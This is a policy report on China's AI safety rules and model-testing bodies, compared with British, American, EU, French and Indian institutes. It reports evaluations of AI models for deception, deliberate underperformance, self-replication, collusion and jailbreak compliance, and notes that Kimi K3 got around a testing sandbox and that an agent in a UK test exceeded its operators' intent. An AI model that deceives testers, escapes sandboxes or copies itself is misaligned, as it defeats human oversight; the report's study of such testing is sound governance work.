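| Stage | Binding duty | Voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ethics review for some sensitive kinds of research | Leave out sensitive weapons data |
| Use inside the company | No apparent duty to test for severe risks | Install a way to stop the system |
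| Publication of the weights | No clear duty to test first | Assess flaws that others could inherit |
| Public chatbot in China | Security assessment and filing, mostly about content | Red-team the model |
| Serious cyber incident | A report to the authorities within hours | Share information about the threat |

The ethics rules, in force since December 2023, come closest to a binding check on development. They require an extra review by outside experts for a few kinds of project, such as highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. A committee could in principle ask whether a model might help with weapons, but it has no set test to apply. Several cities are trying out ethics review services for AI, according to the MIIT officials who counted the standards.

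The rules in the last row apply to companies in general. Since November 2025, they have required most network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. If an escaped model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would clearly have to report it. The developer's duty would be less clear if its own network had not suffered a reportable incident.

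China's rules for AI agents may be hardening. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines under which developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and users should have the final decision. The agencies list "operational loss of control" among the dangers, according to the Straits Times. Such guidelines usually carry no penalties of their own.

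Almost nothing in Chinese law requires a developer to look for severe risks before it trains, uses or publishes a frontier model. Officials can still influence developers informally, because the CAC decides on their filings and local governments fund many of them. A phone call from either can be as persuasive as a regulation. But this pressure depends on officials knowing about a problem, and they may never find out if developers have no duty to test.

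### Will a comprehensive AI law close the gap?

An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, first added AI to the law. The new article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives companies no new duty to test models, though other parts of the amendment raised the fines for breaches of network security. The article may be most useful as a national law that ministries can cite when they write more detailed measures on AI risk.

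Officials promised a broader law several times during 2026. The justice minister said in March that work on AI legislation would speed up, and a vice minister repeated this on 27 May, using the phrase "healthy development of AI". Caixin reported that Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission promised on 3 November to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and on safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Wang also mentioned separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

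No official has given a date for a national AI law, and it may take a while. The State Council included an AI law in its 2023 and 2024 work plans, but used vaguer wording in 2025. Caixin noted in November that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

The State Security minister, Chen Yixin, argued for tighter control in a September 2026 article in a magazine published by the CAC. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called for a system to prevent and control AI risks, closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. He also wanted faster progress on specific laws covering both the development and use of AI, including research. The 2023 measures leave out most research and development, so a law of this scope could apply to a model before the public used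 it.

Chen's proposal may not address the risks that worry foreign safety institutes. His list of threats included political rumours, espionage, leaks through foreign AI products and attacks on critical infrastructure. An early-warning platform built for that list would be designed to detect hostile foreigners and harmful posts, and might do little to detect a Chinese laboratory's model that had learned to deceive its testers. His article is one minister's proposal and has no legal force. The planning commission, which has an interest in a law that helps industry grow, may want a quite different text.

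A draft law that dealt with severe risks would specify which models developers must test, for which abilities, and before which step. It would also specify who could stop developers if the results were bad. Without these provisions, even a long and comprehensive law could leave the present gap unfilled.

### China in international standards bodies

China also tries to shape the standards that other countries use. The main forum for AI is a joint committee of two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC. It held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018, although the American standards institute provides its secretariat. Each participating country has one vote, so China can't impose a standard alone, but it can send many experts and volunteer to write drafts. China has also adopted the committee's standard on how organisations should manage AI as a recommended national standard.

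The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, gives governments a larger role in setting standards. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed standards to the agency for facial recognition and surveillance. Developing countries often adopt the agency's standards because they lack the means to write their own, so a company whose design is accepted may gain customers as well as influence.

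International standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules ask members to base their technical regulations on existing ones. A test method agreed in Geneva can therefore become part of national law years later. In 2024, MIIT and other departments set a target for China to help write at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. The target included standards of every kind, so a standard for describing datasets would count as much as one for testing whether a model can resist shutdown.

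In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 adds WAICO to the forums where countries should align their rules and technical standards. China would have more influence there than in the ISO and IEC committee. It could offer the other members a tested method for checking a chatbot's answers, with question banks and pass marks. China can't yet offer a similar method for the risks of weapons or loss of control, because it hasn't set one for its own companies.

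## How well can China test advanced AI models?

Several Chinese organisations test published AI models for safety, and the broadest programmes cover hacking, deception and self-replication. They have published much less work on biological weapons. None of the main programmes appears to get routine access to frontier models before release, and none can force a developer to act on findings of severe risk. Some of the most detailed public evidence about recent Chinese models comes from the British and American governments.

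### What does a testing body need?

A testing body needs access to a model before its public release, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, argues that testers of such a model also need the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so testers have to do the same and measure what it can do afterwards.

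Testing takes far less computing power than training, but it can still take a lot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 was given ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) for each. That one test of one model could therefore use up to a billion tokens.

The body also needs specialists, such as biologists who know which laboratory step would stop an amateur and can judge whether a model's advice would get the amateur past it. These specialists need secure storage for dangerous questions and answers, and a computer network that the model cannot leave. Even well-funded testers can fail to contain a model, as the British institute found when Kimi K3 got around its sandbox.

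Finally, someone with power has to listen to the testers. The British institute cannot ban a model, but it is part of a government department and has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, so an institute that lost its budget after building good tests would soon be of little use.

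### CAICT's assessments

CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, runs the oldest of the main programmes. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with the industry alliance it manages. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("AI safety governance research report") reports more than 30 participating organisations, over 20 attack methods and more than a million test items. The original benchmark covered legal red lines, data security and social ethics. A 2025 revision added a category for frontier risks.

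CAICT's most relevant results concern models that write code. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Its testers build risky requests from pieces of real open-source software and disguise them with 13 methods of attack. The test set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages.

CAICT rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. AI Safety in China reported the details:

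- People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.
- 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks.
- They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

These are serious findings about some of China's most important developers, and CAICT deserves credit for publishing them. However, a model that writes malicious code may still be unable to break into a network on its own, which takes planning and many correct steps in a row. CAICT also tested models that anyone could already download, so it didn't need the companies' consent, but a "high" rating came too late to keep the weights off the internet.

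CAICT is less open about which models did badly. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, notes that most of the results are anonymous. For example, CAICT reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 percent when testers tried to manipulate it, but did not name the model. Such results are of little use to a hospital or ministry choosing between models. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, in which 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

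For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. The tests were to include coding models, AI smartphones, platforms for developing models, and agents that automate security work. Certificates give careful companies a reason to take part, but participation was voluntary, so companies that expected to fail could stay away.

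Severe risks other than hacking are a small part of this work. CAICT gives loss of control medium-to-low priority, and its November 2025 safety report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The January 2026 report mentions biological and chemical weapons as an example of a danger whose probability is hard to calculate. It also describes several ways to catch a model that hides its abilities from testers, but every example comes from Western organisations such as Anthropic and Apollo Research. CAICT's staff clearly follow this research, but it is less clear whether they have used the methods themselves.

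CAICT writes that the industry has no authoritative, unified testing system and that different organisations' results are hard to compare.

### The benchmark begun under MIIT

A second institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, started to build its own benchmark in July 2026. Chen reported that it was recruiting companies and experts to help, because it considered existing frameworks inadequate. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The designers plan to combine automated stress tests with human oversight and to include jailbreaks.

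The centre had not announced which models it would test, and it asked companies to volunteer as co-builders. Its plan covers 31 risks in five categories. The national standard for chatbots also lists 31 risks, so the centre may have reused that list. If so, the new benchmark could make ordinary products more reliable and give companies a common test for them, but it would add little to what China knows about severe risks, which the standard leaves out.

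### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and results

Shanghai AI Laboratory has the programme most similar to those of the British and American institutes. Its 2025 framework with Concordia AI sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a green model with routine monitoring. A yellow model has crossed an early-warning line and needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

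Assessors decide on a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it and what it can do. The same ability can therefore be acceptable in a closely monitored service but unacceptable in a model that anyone can download.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) then applied the framework to 18 models, eight of them Chinese and the rest from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. The laboratory chose models available before 10 July 2025, so it tested released products and did not need developers to volunteer.

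| Risk | What the testers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Finding a hidden piece of text on a server; turning a software flaw into a working attack | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory instructions; answering or refusing hazardous questions | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinion of a person or another model | Most yellow |
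| Deception | Lying under pressure; doing badly on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Seeming to follow a goal while secretly pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to another machine and running there | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory noted, however, that newer models had lower safety scores on hacking, persuasion and collusion.

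The laboratory tested for an impressive range of risks and included Chinese models. It ran some of its general ability tests with Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, so the two countries' testers already share some tools. The biology result is much weaker. The laboratory honestly reported that it could not rule out the risk, but a minister deciding on a release would need more, and the laboratory itself wrote that it needed more detailed work on how an attacker might proceed.

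Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated in February 2026, covers five areas but leaves out biology, chemistry and collusion. The researchers made the hacking scenarios more complex and studied how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. They also tested ways to reduce the risks, which is useful for developers. The laboratory is still interested in biology. Version 2.0 of the framework, from July 2026, sets red lines for biological and chemical risks, but these aren't much use without tests that can detect when a model has crossed them.

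Researchers at the laboratory and two partner institutions also built PACEbench, a harder hacking test with several machines, uncertain targets and real defences. Seven frontier models completed some simple tasks, but none got past a defence such as a web firewall. The researchers concluded in late 2025 that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks, but that conclusion quickly became outdated.

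### Concordia AI, FlagSafe and other testers

Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks the risks of AI models over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced it in 2025. The platform monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI calls it the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks, and presents it as an alternative to developers' self-assessments. It does not seem to depend on companies signing up.

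In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its *AI Safety in China* reports that by August Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change of method may explain part of the rise.

Concordia AI has no official powers. It has also written guidance with Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.ai. This work gives it good access to developers but makes it a less independent judge of them.

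The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) launched the FlagSafe platform in May 2026 with Peking University and several other institutions, all of which joined voluntarily. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) lists three lines of work: attacking models to find weaknesses, defending them, and looking inside them to see how they reach an answer. The launch notice names no tested models and gives no scores, so it shows which institutions are willing to cooperate but not how well they can test models.

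A growing number of Chinese organisations work on AI safety testing. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's own benchmark as a framework for evaluating frontier risks. Beijing also has a new testing centre for data and AI security, announced in the city government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026). A state evaluation centre for information security led the writing of a white paper on AI risk testing, according to Huanqiu's *永信至诚深度参编《人工智能安全风险测评(2025 年)》白皮书正式发布* (2025). In the same press text, a security company that helped write the white paper advertises more than five million test cases and over 60 connected models.

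Testing a model with five million questions about forbidden content will not show whether it can hack a hospital's network, so more test cases do not necessarily make a better test. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described China's growing group of testers but cautioned that the science of measurement was still immature everywhere, including China.

### A worked example: attacking a simulated company

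The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is an example of a more demanding hacking test. The testers put the model into "The Last Ones", an imitation company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model started with access to the network and had to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The testers recorded how far each model got within the 100-million-token limit.

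| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models, but its average makes it look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one complete attack. This estimate is rough, because a model that succeeds once in only ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

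The network was also easier to attack than a real one. Nobody was defending it, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a way through. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. This is consistent with PACEbench, which found that models failed against real defences, but many small companies have few defences.

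The British and American testers published no threshold for this test, so Kimi K3's score did not trigger any action. A Chinese tester could combine the same test with the zones that Tse and colleagues propose for open-weight models. If the tester set the yellow line at one complete attack in ten attempts, Kimi K3 would reach it. Its developer would then be expected to restrict or stage the release, for example by giving the model only to vetted researchers or offering it only through the developer's own servers. If the model crossed a red line, the developer would suspend the release.

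Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones because developers can't monitor how people use open-weight models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but retraining the model before the test might still have raised its score.

Timing matters as much as the threshold. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their first results on 23 July. Even with authority over Moonshot, they would have had at most four days to decide whether the weights should be published.

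### What have American testers found?

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has evaluated several generations of Chinese models since 2025, starting with DeepSeek's. It found that these lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In November 2025, CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026).

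CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. It found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The model appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but people who run it themselves can still get around its safeguards.

In the joint test with Britain, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. ExploitBench is a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

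Readers in Beijing have some reason to be suspicious of these reports. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China and promotes American technology. It's odd for a security evaluation to include low adoption, which is a commercial weakness rather than a safety risk. CAISI also treats Chinese censorship as a security concern, which Chinese regulators would dispute.

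The hacking results are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench and made it public, so a Chinese laboratory can repeat the test. CAICT's own assessment also found weak safeguards in coding models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, though it used different tests.

Xi complained in Shanghai about the overstretching of "national security" six days before the Kimi K3 results, and he was not responding to a particular evaluation. The most concrete Chinese response to the foreign tests seems to have come from developers. Z.ai published its own ExploitBench score when it released its next model, GLM-5.3. Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks by late October 2026, according to a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter. The foreign tests may not have caused either change, since both companies also had customers and Chinese regulators to consider.

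### What do Chinese developers publish?

Z.ai is the best recent example of a Chinese developer changing a release because of a safety concern. On 14 August 2026 it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model first. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also published the model's score on a second hacking benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using their strongest models for this kind of work.

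Two weeks can give defenders time to use the model to find flaws in their own software and fix them before attackers get the weights. The delay does less for the safeguards inside the model, since users can still remove them after the release. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of a staged approach, but three of the eight contributors to their framework work for Z.ai. Tse and colleagues don't name the partners or report what the partners found, so an outsider cannot tell whether the partners could have persuaded Z.ai to wait longer.

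Moonshot has been less informative about Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the document that accompanies the model, compares the model's abilities with those of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and others. NVIDIA's page for the model, *Kimi-K3*, lists the collection, labelling and properties of the testing data as undisclosed. Any limits Moonshot has since put on its own service would not affect copies that people run elsewhere.

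DeepSeek put its R1 model through peer review at the journal *Nature* in 2025. Few developers have done this, and Tse and colleagues cite it as good practice. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades for safety to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

Companies have published more about their procedures than about their results. In July 2025, 18 companies that had signed the industry alliance's safety pledge described 43 practices, including their safety teams, red-team methods and emergency plans. Readers mostly can't check these disclosures yet, but CAICT suggests that sandbox tests and work with third parties could help verify them in future.

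### Which capacities does China have?

| Need | Public evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Z.ai's partners tested GLM-5.3 before its weights came out; no general duty to allow this | Thin |
| Computing power | Shanghai AI Laboratory ran models with up to 685 billion parameters | Exists for ordinary tests; unclear for large-scale retraining |
| Cyber specialists | CAICT's coding tests and PACEbench | Exists |
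| Biology specialists | Written tests and monitoring, without a firm conclusion from Shanghai | Thin in public |
| Secure facilities | Few public details | Cannot be judged |
| Standing | Certificates and voluntary risk zones | Thin |

The entries for cyber and biology differ partly because hacking is easier to test. A computer can check whether a model broke into a machine. Testing whether a model would help an amateur make a virus requires biologists, a realistic idea of where amateurs fail, and ideally a safe experiment with real people. China has plenty of biologists, but the published programmes don't show a team of them with the time and permission to do this work.

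The public record may also understate China's ability to test AI models. The security ministries and the military have their own reasons to find out how well AI can hack, and they would not publish the results. Secret tests could protect Chinese networks, but they would not help a foreign institute decide whether to trust a Chinese result.

Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The conference did not rank the countries, so these figures cannot show whether China is above or below average.

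More technical skill would not give China's AI testers authority over developers. In an interview that ChinAI summarised, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China's regulation of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the law to let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of an AI system in extreme cases. At present, if Shanghai AI Laboratory put a new Alibaba or DeepSeek model in the red zone, it could publish the result and alert officials but could not itself stop the release.

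## Which models exist for a national AI safety institute?

Governments have built AI safety institutes in five main ways. Britain has a testing institute inside a government department, the United States has a small centre within its standards agency, and the European Union has an office that can enforce the law. France and India coordinate existing institutions, while Singapore placed its institute in a university and South Korea placed its in a public research institute. China has a rough counterpart to each, but every counterpart lacks something important that the foreign body has.

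| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union | France and India | Singapore and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal home | Science and technology department | Standards agency in the Commerce Department | European Commission | Existing agencies and universities | A university; a state-funded research institute |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access, order changes and fine | None of their own | None of their own |
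| Access to models | Before release, by agreement | By voluntary agreement | By law | Whatever the members can arrange | By cooperation |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Very small | Over 125 in 2025, only some on advanced models | Mostly the members' own | South Korea planned about 30 |
| Budget | £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced | About $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's | India: about $2.5 million over five years for its whole AI safety programme | Singapore: S$50 million to found the host centre |
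| Main output | Model tests, research and free tools | Guidelines and model tests | Guidance and enforcement | Research projects and shared tests | Research and joint tests |
| Independence | Answers to ministers but publishes awkward findings | Staff informally report to the White House | Part of the EU's executive; courts can review its fines | Depends on each member | Some distance from ministers, who still fund it |
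| Closest Chinese body | CAICT | TC260 | CAC | CnAISDA | Shanghai AI Laboratory |

### A testing institute inside government: the United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It can't demand access to a model or delay a release, so it depends on companies to let it test their models early. By mid-2026, the institute reported that it had such access to leading models, along with privileged knowledge of how developers build them. It also had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

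Many of these people come from the companies whose models they test. Between them, the chief scientist and the research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such experience is hard to find elsewhere, but hiring from these companies gives some support to the old criticism that safety institutes are too close to industry.

The institute mainly produces test results. It publishes some of them and shares others only with developers and ministers. It had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. The institute also has over £15 million for research grants.

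In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its research changed less than the new name suggests. The institute still studies whether models behave as their developers intend, whether they could copy themselves or evade control, and how they influence people's opinions.

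The institute has grown in importance since then, but in the summer of 2026 an AI agent in one of its own tests went beyond what its operators intended. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, lists this case with similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The minister said that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented all of them. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings. It is now restricting internet access during tests, monitoring them in real time and strengthening its sandboxes.

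In October, the government responded to the year's incidents by announcing an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury didn't say how many years the money has to cover, so the institute's new annual budget is unclear. The work on standards will make the institute a little more like its American counterpart.

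The leaders of the UK AI Security Institute have good access to the top of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became vice-chair in September and also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In late November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to the prime minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

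The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An institute that publishes its own failure and tells the prime minister that present methods may not be enough has some independence in practice. This was a fairly easy test, though, because Burnham was calling for international action on AI that same day. A public warning about a company the government was trying to attract to Britain would be a harder test.

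CAICT is China's closest match to the British institute, since it also tests many models from inside the government. But it lacks the British institute's early access to models and pays less attention to severe risks.

### A centre within a standards agency: the United States

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in less than three years. Under all three names, it has been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards.

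The centre's mission changed when it was first renamed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the commercial potential of AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

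The second change seems to be mostly in wording. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. The centre's current task list starts almost exactly like the 2025 list that SSTI, an American science policy organisation, reproduced, but with "SI" in place of "AI".

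NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in the federal government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for backdoors and helps industry write voluntary standards.

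The centre is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and to help ensure US dominance of international standards, which would be unusual tasks for a purely scientific body. They give a foreign government good reason to check the centre's measurements, though they don't make those measurements wrong.

Other agencies handle classified testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring advanced models' hacking ability. These agencies also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the head of the NSA decides when developers and researchers may see the results. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, therefore also has a part in testing, although its technical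 knowledge presumably comes from the other two agencies.

The government also has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It finished the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what companies had agreed to or which models they were expected to submit.

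#### How much money does the American centre have?

Published figures for the centre's funding differ, but all are small. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more, says Congress gave the centre $10 million out of $55 million for NIST's AI work. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, puts current funding at $11 million. IFP, an American think tank, gives an operational budget of $15 million, which may include money from other parts of NIST.

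The administration has asked Congress to raise the $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year to pay for more work on cyber, chemical and biological threats, and on Chinese frontier models. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a legal basis, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The British institute's £66 million is already not far below that.

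#### Can it publish what it finds?

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its evaluations. He asked the White House to let it continue, partly because its reports help American companies avoid insecure Chinese models.

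The halt can't have been complete at first, since the centre and its British counterpart published their joint test of Kimi K3 in July. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. If the July publication was an exception, its focus on a Chinese model may be relevant.

The centre has also lost its leaders. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.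 The Associated Press later described an informal arrangement of this kind.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that industry dislikes. Others expect a centre closer to the president to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, since the White House could fund more tests but publish fewer results. For now, more evidence supports the critics, because the reports have stopped and the larger budget is only a request.

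China's closest equivalent is TC260, but it is only a partial match. It is a committee of experts from many organisations, and it has no team that tests frontier models and no testing agreements with developers. To copy the American design, China would have to attach some of the testers at CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory to a standards body.

### An office with legal powers: the European Union

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It writes guidance and supports European AI companies. Unlike the British and American bodies, it also enforces a law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use the Act's full powers over developers of general-purpose models, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

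Suppose that the office suspects a chatbot's underlying model of being dangerously good at hacking. It could proceed in four steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents, including the results of the developer's own tests.
2. If these don't settle the matter, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it. It can appoint outside experts to do this.
3. If the risk is serious, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
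4. If the developer has broken the rules or refuses to cooperate, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, which is several times the British institute's annual budget.

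These powers are strong but limited. A developer doesn't need the office's permission to release a model, so the office will often investigate models that people already use. For an open-weight model, a recall would come too late. The office oversees general-purpose models directly, but other authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

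The office may also be understaffed. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technical experts, lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and many of them did not work on advanced models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Commission was expanding the office's staff as enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The office is funded from the Commission's budget, which makes a direct comparison with the British institute difficult.

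The office is not independent of politics either. The Commission also wants European AI companies to grow and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the large developers are based, so it could have reasons unrelated to safety to treat a company leniently. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which gives some protection against arbitrary decisions, but there is less protection if the Commission chooses not to act.

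The CAC is the European office's closest Chinese counterpart, since it can also keep an AI product off the market. It steps in earlier, but mainly to check content. The European rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks, including help with weapons and loss of control, and the office can check their work. For those risks, China has no published equivalent of the office's right to demand access to a model.

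### A network of existing institutions: France and India

France announced its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, shortly before it hosted the 2025 summit. INESIA is a network of four existing organisations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and a state team of experts on digital regulation. The government chose not to create a new legal body for it. Two government offices steer the network, one that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister and one in the economy ministry that is responsible for business.

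Each member of INESIA keeps its own staff, money and legal powers. This let France start quickly with people who already knew how to test software and equipment. It also makes France's spending on AI safety hard to total, since the work is spread over four budgets. INESIA has no separate right to see a model before release, so its access depends on what its members and the government can arrange with developers.

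India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025, with what it calls a hub-and-spoke design. A small central team works within the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, while universities and other partners take on research projects. The projects include work on bias, deepfake detection and tools for testing models, which are closer to India's everyday concerns than to the weapons research in London. In November 2025, national guidelines gave the institute a technical role in advising a new group of officials on AI risks and standards, but it can't fine a company or stop a release.

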